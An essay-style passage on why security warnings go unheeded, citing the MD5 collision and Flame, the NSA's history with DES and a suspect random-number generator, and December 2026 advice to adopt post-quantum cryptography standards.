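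Warnings can also fail because people wait for a demonstration. In 2004 researchers published collisions in MD5, a widely used hash function, showing that they could make two different files produce the same code. Many systems went on using it. In 2012 investigators discovered that Flame, spying software, had used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a Microsoft update. Although the proof was public, organisations had put off the change because it was inconvenient and nobody had visibly suffered yet. Whitehouse made a similar complaint about those who argue that quantum computers capable of breaking encryption "may never turn up".

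The NSA's history gives reasons both to heed its unexplained advice and to distrust it. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA kept secret the reasons for parts of the design of DES, an encryption standard, and outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Academics published a new type of attack around 1990 and found DES surprisingly resistant. Don Coppersmith, one of its designers, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known of the attack twenty years earlier and had strengthened the design against it. But after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator it had promoted, NIST withdrew the generator. The NSA's December 2026 advice was to adopt public standards that outside cryptographers had studied for years, which limits how much anyone has to trust the agency.

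If the switch to post-quantum cryptography succeeds, nothing dramatic will happen, and some people will conclude that the warning was false. They can judge it properly only if the labs eventually publish the discoveries. Even if the weakness turns out to be minor, that would not show that hurrying was a mistake, because people had to decide in December, when there was a good chance it was serious.
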